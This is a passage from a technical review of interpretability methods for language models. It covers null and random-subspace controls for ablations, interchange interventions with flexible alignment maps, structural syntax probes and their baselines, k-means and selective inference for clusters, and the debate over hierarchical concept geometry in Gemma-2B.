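A direction can beat these null networks without encoding the concept it appears to encode. One network failed to learn its equation, with an error of 98 percent, yet its best directions beat the null on all four concepts. One of them correlated at 0.96 with x − 30t, which describes how a wave should move. But x ranges only from −1 to 1 while 30t ranges from 0 to 30, so x − 30t depends almost entirely on time. After the researchers removed the effect of time, the correlation was −0.04.

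Shuffling can be a demanding control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests directions that are supposed to influence a model's answer, found shuffled labels more demanding than random directions with realistic covariance, because shuffling kept the whole fitting procedure. Shuffling can also keep more of the data's structure. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with data that drift while the agents learn. Shuffling only within blocks of time preserved the drift and gave false positives in 6 percent of cases, close to the intended 5 percent. The paper adds that a test that never detects anything would also do well on null data. The analysis therefore also needs to be run on data that contain the structure, such as vectors built from a known tree, to show that it can find it.

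### Removing part of the activations

The nulls so far test whether structure is present. Interventions, which test whether the model uses it, need controls of their own.

The ablation formula in the first section removes a single direction. Replacing each activation vector h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are k perpendicular vectors of length 1, removes k directions. Removing 50 directions will usually do more damage than removing five, whatever they represent, so the natural control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses this control to study how a language model keeps track of line length. The researchers identified a small subspace that encodes the number of characters so far and removed it. This had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. That is better evidence than a general loss of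 accuracy, because the damage was almost entirely confined to the predictions that should depend on the character count.

A control subspace may not be a fair comparison even if it has the same dimension as the subspace being tested. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of a vector's squared length. For six dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.15 percent. A subspace chosen because the activations vary a lot along it can contain far more, and deleting it may do harm simply because more is removed. *DecodeShare* (2026) therefore matches its control subspaces to the tested one in both dimension and the amount removed.

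One random control is also too few. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the rate at which a random direction flipped the model's choice ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across three draws at the same layer, so a researcher who drew only one could have reached either conclusion. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages over five random subspaces and adds a subspace taken from a separately initialised model that solves the same task. This stricter control tests whether the directions are specific to this model or whether directions from any trained model would work equally well.

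*Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of how ablation can miss information that a model holds in two places. Two components each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting just one component to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But if the input is 0, setting either component to 1 changes the output to 1. Inserting a different value can therefore detect a dependence that ablation misses.

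An improvement after an intervention can be misleading too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits that remove language-related directions to improve a model's reasoning in many languages. Some of the gain can come from the model switching to English or Chinese. When answers had to be both correct and in the language of the question, the edit that maximised accuracy did worse.

### When a causal test can't fail

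A more ambitious test compares a network with an entire algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The relevant part is rarely a set of individual neurons, so the researcher first trains an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates, then uses the inverse of φ to convert the result back into activations.

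Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, this test can succeed for practically any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, because some φ aligns the two perfectly. The proof assumes that the network is large enough for the algorithm, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The activations then identify the input, so φ can work like a lookup table that finds the right output for every swap and an activation that produces it.

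The experiments went further than the theorem by finding alignments even in networks that couldn't do the task. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Flexible maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia starts to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map achieved a near-perfect match at every checkpoint before that. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

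*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but questions how much it matters. It argues that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much, because a good explanation has to predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child might learn to judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If we explain this by a general notion of sameness, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions.

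Sutter and colleagues found that their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Ordinary held-out data are therefore too easy a test. Test cases should differ from the training data in a way that the claimed algorithm would handle but a lookup table would not. Researchers should run the same test on the random network.

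Restricting φ to linear maps helps only partly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry-the-one step in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. They didn't find one with a rotation, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found two dimensions in which swaps reliably changed the tens digit as the carrying algorithm predicts. Yet when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of dimensions.

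The map had connected two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that shifts the answer by ten. The same method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1b preferred a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss of accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use those two dimensions for carrying.

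Researchers partly disagree about whether such cases are illusions. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described swaps that rely on directions the later layers do not use, and considered these swaps unfaithful to the model. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may well include such directions. The addition result avoids much of this dispute because it is also supported by an ablation test. A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the output, and the ablation, with its random controls, shows whether the model normally depends on that subspace.

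### Matching the null to the claim

In each row below, the null keeps the likeliest ordinary explanation of the result and lacks the structure itself.

| Claim | Null that would threaten it | What the null keeps | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree:** the activations encode a sentence's syntax | Vectors from the same positions in other sentences, with a new probe and the same decoder | Word order and realistic vectors | The null reaches the same UUAS |
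| **Clusters:** concepts form separate groups | Random vectors with the same mean and covariance, with the same rule for choosing the number of groups | The directions in which the activations vary most | The null's groups are as compact and stable |
| **Graph:** decoded links match known relations | The decoded graph, rewired so that every node keeps its number of links | Hubs and the total number of links | The rewired graph matches as many relations |
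| **Plan:** the model has formed a plan and acts on it | The same decoder trained on the prompt's words alone; for the causal part, swaps in random subspaces matched in dimension and size of change | What the prompt gives away about the outcome; the general disturbance from a swap | The prompt predicts the outcome as well, or random swaps change behaviour as much |

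## Syntax trees read from language models

Since 2019, researchers have used most of the controls described so far to test the claim that language models encode dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. This claim is therefore a good case for seeing how much of a decoded structure remains after those controls.

### What the probe learns to do

To train their structural probe, Hewitt and Manning search for the matrix B that minimises

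Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in s, d_T(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the true tree, and the squared length is the probe's estimate of that number. For the example sentence from the first section, the ten measured distances were off by 1.9 in total. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so that sentence adds 3.8/25, or about 0.15, to the loss. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the loss.

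This loss and the UUAS of the decoded spanning tree measure different things. A twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, but its tree links only 19 of them. So 90% of the terms in the loss are for unlinked pairs, and overestimating the distances for those pairs doesn't make the decoded tree less accurate.

### What the controls already reach

Hewitt and Manning trained the same probe on several kinds of vectors that should not contain a parse. The last two columns below show each score as a share of the BERT-large score, which is the headline result, and of the score for ELMo, the older model they built their controls from.

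| Source of the tree | UUAS | Share of BERT-large | Share of ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 | 32% | 35% |
| Each word joined to the next, no vectors | 48.9 | 59% | 64% |
| Averages of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 63% | 67% |
| Random layer on top of trained word vectors | 59.8 | 72% | 78% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 93% | 100% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 97% | |
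| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 100% | |

The random layer should be compared with ELMo's first layer, which has the same design and size and receives the same word vectors. Training that layer adds 17.2 points. The larger gap between the random layer and BERT-large also reflects differences in architecture, size and training text. Hewitt and Manning did not test a BERT with random weights.

The shares make the result look weaker than it is, because links between neighbouring words are easy to find. The chain's score, 48.9 percent, is also the proportion of reference links that join neighbours. Even if the BERT-large probe found all of those, the other 33.6 points of its score would have to come from the longer links, which make up the remaining 51.1 percent. The probe therefore recovers at least 66 percent of the longer links, which word order alone can't explain. The same calculation gives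 at least 55 percent for ELMo and 21 percent for the random layer.

With 82.5 percent of links correct, the tree for a twenty-word sentence has about three wrong links out of 19, which casts some doubt on the conclusion that the vectors contain entire trees.

Other measures separate the models from the controls less clearly. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words is 0.58 for the chain, 0.73 for the random layer, 0.83 for ELMo and 0.86 for BERT-large, so the random layer reaches 85 percent of BERT-large's score. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length of a word's transformed vector match its depth in the tree. This probe identifies the root in about 90 percent of sentences with BERT-large and in 54 percent with context-free word vectors. A word's identity helps predict whether it is the root, because the root is usually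 the main verb and some words are much more likely than others to be main verbs.

### The probe against a parser

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the distance function and changed the training objective. Their loss, borrowed from a standard parser, is the total length of the reference tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. In the example sentence, the four reference links add up to 4.5. If the distance between "The" and "old" fell to 1.0, the minimum spanning tree would use that link instead and its total would be 4.3, giving a loss of 0.2. The loss is zero whenever the decoded tree is correct, even if the remaining distances are inaccurate.

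Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser's training objective with the original probe's on a multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, while the original probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When they replaced each method's distances with path lengths in its own decoded tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because researchers understand it better. Both methods read the same activations but scored differently, so neither score measures the model alone.

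When a reviewer objected to building trees into the training, Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the original probe trains on the same trees. This is correct, but it means the objection applies to both methods. Neither can show what structure a researcher would find without parsed sentences to learn from. One attempt without parsed sentences, described in the second section, did about as well as the chain, but it used the models' predictions instead of distances between activations, so it doesn't settle the question either.

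A supervised probe can test the narrower claim that, under some linear map, distances between a trained layer's word representations fit the syntax trees of new sentences much better than distances from an untrained layer do. Linguists supplied the trees, but the gap between the trained and untrained layers has to come from the model's training.

### Could the probe have memorised the answers?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "dog" gets the third rule, every "dog" in the data attaches to the last word of its sentence. No language model could have learned these rules from text, so a probe can only follow them by memorising which rule each word has. Selectivity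 is the probe's accuracy on real syntactic links minus its accuracy on the random rules.

They ran the test on ELMo's first layer. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a single matrix, and the other probes are small neural networks:

| Probe | Real links | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
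| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Dropout, which randomly blanks part of the input during training, made the bilinear probe more selective but barely helped the networks. The network with one hidden layer learned the nonsense task slightly better than syntax, so its 92.3 percent accuracy on syntax is weak evidence that ELMo represents syntax.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On parts of speech, a linear probe scores 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity is 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

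Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe. Like the bilinear probe, it scores pairs with one matrix, but its scores have to be distances, which leaves it less freedom. A high score on the random rules also doesn't prove that a probe memorised anything on the real task, and the structural probe did badly on context-free vectors, where it could rely only on memorised facts about words. A more likely problem is that the probe combines what it memorised with information from the model. From 40,000 parsed sentences, it could learn that "the" attaches to a noun shortly after it, and it would then need only word classes and positions from the model.

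### Sentences that make no sense

A probe might also use meaning. It could link "chased" to "cats" without any grammar, because dogs chase cats. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this clue in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* by replacing many content words in English test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form. "The old dog chased cats" might become "The plim dorve chased glabs", which has the same tree. They trained their probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions.

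With the parser-style probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors with added position information by 20.4 points. The structural probe, scored by distance correlation, lost more of its advantage. Its strongest baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the positions most often linked in the training data, which approximates the best score possible from position alone. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the plain chain at 0.584.

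Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. Using meaning helps a probe trained on ordinary text, so the probe may fail when meaning is removed even if the vectors still encode the tree. Training the probe on nonsense as well would be a fairer test, but they didn't have enough invented words. They also point out that undirected trees leave out much of the syntax. Five words allow 125 such trees, but over a billion once each link has a direction and one of 36 grammatical labels.

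Invented words may also confuse the model. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided this by replacing content words with real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical context. They tested five languages with a probe that also predicts the direction of each link. Its score is the percentage of words attached to the right head, which is a stricter measure than UUAS. The model is multilingual BERT, and the table includes three baselines: its context-free word vectors, a copy with those vectors but random layers above them, and a copy with only random weights.

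| Language | Trained, normal text | Trained, nonsense | Word vectors, nonsense | Random layers, nonsense | All random, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 35.8 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 34.9 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 45.2 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 44.2 | 41.1 | 34.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 |

On nonsense text, the best baseline in each language reaches between 55 and 67 percent of the trained model's score. The trained model's lead hardly depends on whether the text makes sense. In English it is 28.6 points on normal text and 28.3 on nonsense, and in German it grows from 34.7 to 36.8. Plausible meaning seems to help the baselines about as much as it helps the trained model, so it can't explain the difference between them.

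This result is more favorable to the probing literature than the result with invented words. The two studies used different probes and scores, so their drops in performance are not directly comparable, but part of the 15.4-point fall may come from unfamiliar words rather than missing meaning. Arps and colleagues also used a milder test, which replaced only 36 to 47 percent of tokens, depending on the language, and left words such as "the" and "of" in place. Nouns that are usually subjects also tend to remain subjects.

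The generative model mGPT lost more than BERT in every language, up to 12.6 points in Arabic. mGPT processes text from left to right, so a word's vector contains nothing about a head that comes later. Most current chatbots have the same limitation, so BERT's results are an optimistic guide to them.

### How much depends on words standing close together

The experiments described so far are old and used models that were small even by the standards of 2023. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, from August 2026, tests which links the original probe recovers in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, the team trained 64-dimensional probes at many depths, chose the best one, and scored it separately on each of 42 grammatical relations, such as subject, object or determiner.

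The probe's scores vary widely across grammatical relations. It does best on fixed phrases and on the "was" of passive verbs, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Rarity doesn't explain the low scores, because some equally rare relations score far higher. On average, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words, then levels off.

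The team then predicted each relation's score from three quantities: the mean m and the standard deviation s of the logarithm of the distance in words, and a measure H of how diverse the head words are. For BERT the fitted equation is

score = 1.045 − 0.252m + 0.163s − 0.082H

Doubling all the distances in a relation raises m by ln 2, about 0.69, and leaves s unchanged, so it lowers the predicted score by 17.5 points. The same calculation for the other models gives:

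| Model | Best UUAS | Variance explained | Points lost when distance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 74% | 17.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | 61% | 15.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | 70% | 15.0 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 | 74% | 15.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | 75% | 13.4 |

The diversity measure is an entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head in that relation, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads with a similarity of 0 give H = 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H falls to 0.15 bits, because the two words nearly count as one. BERT's score drops by about eight points for each extra bit.

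The study interprets this as a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax, but it could equally be a limit of the probe. The probe has to use one matrix to place every head at the right distance from its dependents, which is harder when the heads are varied, even if the model represents them all in the same way.

These figures describe differences between relations, not the share of the probe's success that comes from closeness. The study doesn't report what distance explains by itself, but in BERT, mean distance and head diversity together explain 69 percent of the variance, and adding the spread of distances raises this to 74 percent. Hewitt and Manning's results give a rough upper limit on the share of success due to closeness, since links between neighbours can make up at most 48.9 of BERT-large's 82.5 points, or 59 percent.

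A probe that relied on word order would also become less accurate with distance. The chain is the extreme case, since it gets every link between adjacent words right and every longer link wrong. But the probe must be using something other than closeness for links like the one from "think" to "needs" in "I think he needs cookies". Its accuracy on these links barely falls with distance, although they can span 17 words or more.

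As a control, the team used a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its best UUAS was 9.3 percent, and the effect of distance disappeared. The team concluded that the pattern in the other models doesn't come from the scoring method or the parsed sentences. But random trees would score about 9.3 percent on this data, and a probe that performs at chance can't show a decline with distance.

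The score is also suspiciously low. A model trained on shuffled text still has a different vector for each word, and Hewitt and Manning got 26.8 percent from context-free word vectors. Arps and colleagues attached more than a third of words to the right head even with a fully random network. There may have been an error in fitting this probe or in matching tokens to words. A network with trained word vectors and random layers would be a more useful comparison, because its probe would probably score well above chance and could show whether the decline appears even when the layers are untrained.

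### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

Hewitt and Manning suggested that a model might use tree distances to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is right next to it. In the tree, "are" is one link from "keys" and three from "cabinet", so a model that encodes tree distance could choose the right noun by taking the nearer one. If models work this way, those with more accurate trees should make fewer agreement errors.

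In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the probes' scores with the models' results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

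With the structural probe, models that scored ten points higher on UUAS scored an average of 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.117). Probe scores explained about 5 percent of the variation between models, and scores from a probe that also predicts the direction of links explained none. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 32 models. For the structural probe, the reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of 3, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

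Only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant link with any of the syntax probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe unrelated to syntax also significantly predicted one phenomenon, how well models handle irregular word forms. They had trained that probe to predict how similar two words are in an older set of context-free word vectors.

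One could reply that an average over all links is the wrong measure to compare. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, warn that aggregate scores treat syntax as a single ability, even though languages mark structure in several ways, including word order, endings and function words. Subjects of active verbs make up only about 8 percent of the links in the usual test set, so a probe could miss many of them and still score well.

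Agarwal and colleagues anticipated this by checking the one link that matters for each pair, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four difficult sets of sentences they chose, the probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models, while two unrelated coin tosses would match 50 percent of the time. The result was similar when they compared whole trees within each model. At least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right in only eight of the 67 sets.

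These results are evidence against the simple account that a model uses the distances the probe finds to determine agreement. The model may still use the encoded structure in a form that a linear probe captures badly, or for tasks that BLiMP doesn't test. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any activations, and they describe the results of earlier interventions as mixed. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues edited the information that a syntax probe relies on, and the model's predictions changed in the expected direction, but not consistently across models and probes.

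The evidence supports the claim that training puts information about dependency links into activations, beyond what word order, word identity and untrained layers provide. This claim has held up in several model families and on nonsense text. But a high UUAS doesn't establish that the activations form a tree, as the second section explains. Nor does the evidence establish that models use such a tree to predict the next word. To show that, editing the distance between a verb and its subject would have to change the verb's form, while an equally large edit elsewhere would have to leave it unchanged.

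## Clusters and concept hierarchies

The k-means algorithm places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. The points nearest to each centre form a cluster. The algorithm produces these clusters whether or not the data contain groups.

K-means clusters can explain most of the variance in data that has no groups. In a large sample from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, k-means with k = 2 splits the data at 0. Each centre is the average of its half, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, away from the mean. The share of the variance that the clusters explain is the variance of the centres divided by the total variance, which here is 0.80², or 64 percent. Four clusters explain 88 percent of the variance in the same single-peaked data, and eight explain 97 percent.

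Splitting two real groups of equal size, with averages four standard deviations apart, would explain about 81 percent of the variance, which is not very far from the 64 percent for a single normal distribution. Both figures shrink in many dimensions. If the longest direction of a normally distributed cloud accounts for a share s of its variance, k-means with k = 2 cuts across that direction and explains 0.64s of the total. A cloud without groups would therefore give a split that explains 6.4 percent of the variance if its longest direction accounted for 10 percent.

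### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

A researcher might try to confirm the two clusters with a t-test. With 100 points from the bell curve, each half has about 50 points. Their averages differ by 1.60, and the standard deviation within each half is only 0.60, because the cut has removed all overlap. The t statistic is

1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

which corresponds to a p-value below one in a billion billion. Collecting more data makes matters worse, since 1,000 points give a t statistic of about 42.

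The test is circular because k-means splits the data to make the halves as different as possible, while the t-test assumes that the researcher chose them without looking at the data. This mistake, commonly called double dipping (*Post-clustering difference testing*, 2022), is widespread in biology, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters.

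*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that splitting the data into a training half and a test half does not help. Suppose the training half puts the boundary between clusters at 0. The researcher still has to assign each test point to a cluster by which side of 0 it is on, so the test points above 0 again average 0.80 and those below average −0.80. In 2,000 simulated data sets with no groups, the ordinary test on held-out points rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

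Gao and colleagues repair the test by changing the comparison. Their p-value is the share of data sets with a difference at least as large as the observed one, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have returned these same two clusters. To calculate it, they slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one of their examples the centres are 4 apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance D of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then

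p = P(D ≥ 4) / P(D ≥ 2.8)

If those two probabilities were 0.001 and 0.02, the ordinary test would give 0.001 and the corrected one 0.05. This approach is called selective inference, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to k-means.

Held-out data can work if the researcher splits each measurement instead of the set of points. Suppose a point x has normal noise with a known variance. The researcher draws fresh noise z with the same variance and makes two copies, x + z and x − z. The noise in the two copies is uncorrelated and, because it is jointly normal, independent. The researcher can then cluster the first copies, carry the labels over, and test the second copies. This test is fair because the labels don't depend on the noise in the values being tested. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) mentions several such methods,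 including data thinning and data fission.

Wu and colleagues' own method is more useful for hierarchies, because it gives a p-value for every merge in a tree of clusters. Ordinary hierarchical clustering starts with single points and always merges the two closest clusters. Their method instead chooses each merge at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between two clusters and τ sets the amount of randomness. A small τ hardly changes the tree, but the known probabilities allow an exact correction for the selection. Another procedure uses the p-values to estimate the number of clusters and limits the risk of overestimating it. In 100 runs on 30 points from two groups, its most common estimate was the correct one, two.

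These tests can mislead when applied to activations, because Gao and colleagues assume that the points are independent and that the noise is equally large in every direction. Tokens from one document are not independent, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the test could reject the null hypothesis for a long cloud without groups. Even a valid rejection establishes only that two averages differ. If vectors that record word position are spaced evenly along a line, they form no groups, but cutting the line anywhere produces two parts with different averages. Comparing activations with synthetic vectors that have the same mean and covariance, as described among the controls above, tests a claim about separate groups more directly.

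### Splitting again and again

Repeated splitting always produces a hierarchy. On the bell curve, k-means cuts first at 0 and then cuts the halves at −0.98 and 0.98, which gives a tree with two branches and four leaves.

One recent analysis applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. It collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 and used a million of them to find 64 clusters. It then split every cluster in two, five times in a row, to reach 2,048 clusters. The procedure guarantees the nesting and the five levels of splits, so the evidence for a hierarchy in the model has to come from what the clusters contain.

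Some of the hierarchies look convincing. In one, a cluster of nouns splits into physical things and social or abstract ones. The physical things split again into objects and spaces, and the social or abstract ones into groups and concepts. But a cluster of verbs does not split in any meaningful way, and "is", "was", "are" and "be" appear on both sides of the split.

In the same analysis, a language model also compared two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that nearby activations come from similar text. It is weaker evidence that the clusters are separate groups, because neighbouring slices of a continuum would pass the same test. It is weaker still as evidence for the hierarchy, because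 accuracy was already nearly perfect with the first 64 clusters, before any binary splits. Drawing the second set from the cluster's sibling, the other half of the same split, would test whether the split reflects a difference a reader can recognise.

On the same task, the judge recognised features from a sparse autoencoder only 79 percent of the time. But the comparison was uneven, because each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets and each autoencoder feature had about 39. The judge could therefore be shown the most typical 0.01 percent of a cluster's snippets, but had to be shown about half of a feature's.

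Finally, the analysis replaced an activation with one pointing toward a cluster's centre. After "import java", the model normally continued with names from Java's own library. With the centre of a cluster for the token "org" patched in, it continued as if the last token were "org". This direction clearly affects the model's output, but an average of "org" activations should act like "org" wherever the cluster boundaries lie, so the result does not support the tree. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds and running it on an untrained network are obvious controls, but both were left for later.

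### The dispute over concept geometry

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derive a hierarchy from theory instead of an algorithm. They work with the model's last step, where each vocabulary token has an unembedding vector. The larger that vector's dot product with the final activation, the more probable the token.

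They look for a vector for each concept. Adding the vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. They prove from this requirement that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. The "mammal" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular vector. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile are the corners of a solid called a polytope.

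Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. As they had predicted, each parent vector in the language model Gemma-2B was nearly at a right angle to the step from parent to child, with a cosine close to 0. They found much the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

The measurement depends on a step called whitening, which rescales the unembedding vectors γ(y) so that they vary equally in every direction:

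g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Some such choice is unavoidable because the model's behaviour doesn't determine which vectors are at right angles. If we multiply all the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the activations, every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues give a theoretical argument for whitening, but they also report that the right angles disappear without it.

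Critics objected that whitening produces these patterns almost by itself. They ran the same code on categories of unrelated objects and on unembedding vectors with random values, and found similar right angles and polytopes.

A small example explains why. Suppose whitening has made the vectors of four words, "dog", "cloud", "spoon" and "Tuesday", perpendicular to each other, with length 1. Call all four words the parent category and the first two the child, and use averages as the concept vectors:

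- parent = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- child = (½, ½, 0, 0)
- child − parent = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the first and last vectors is 0, although the categories are nonsense. The same holds for any nested categories of perpendicular words. Whitening can make all the words almost exactly perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the angles should still be close to 90 degrees.

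The polytopes are even less informative. Four points form a solid unless they all lie in one plane, which is practically impossible for random points in 2,048 dimensions, so four random points would almost certainly form a polytope too.

One reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed polytopes, but the corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. One would expect this if the words in a real category have something in common. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.10. If the vectors instead have an average pairwise cosine of 0.1, the length rises to 0.33. The model therefore affects the polytope's size but has little effect on its shape.

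The critics also pointed to a plot in which joy and sadness seemed to be at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The defence was that the plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When one was estimated from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, so the two were neither perpendicular nor opposite.

### What the shuffled comparisons add

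Park and colleagues added controls in a later version of the paper. In the main one, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "sandwich", and repeated the analysis. They also paired each concept with a random parent. The results for the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child were:

| Vectors | Words used for each concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
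| Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real, random parent | All | Far below 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 |
| Real | A separate random 70 percent | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | A separate random 70 percent | Around −0.2 |

They take the random-parent result as evidence that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimensions, but it does not show that. If a concept and a random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the step from the parent to the concept has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, so high dimensions alone would put this control far below 0.

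The third row supports the critics, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling the vectors makes the categories meaningless, but the right angles remain because the child category's words are also in the parent's list. Using a separate 70 percent of the words for each concept breaks this overlap. The right angles then remain with real vectors but not with shuffled ones, so Park and colleagues conclude that the angles reflect meaning.

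The −0.2 arises because shuffled categories have nothing in common except the words themselves, so leaving out different words affects the cosine. For perpendicular words and plain averages, the expected cosine is −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of parent words per child word. This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. Real categories also have a common direction, which remains when words are left out.

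That common direction is the paper's best-supported finding, and a simpler test establishes it directly. Park and colleagues estimated each concept vector from 70 percent of its words and projected the other 30 percent onto it. The held-out words scored close to 1, which means full membership, and random words scored close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, and shuffling removed that similarity.

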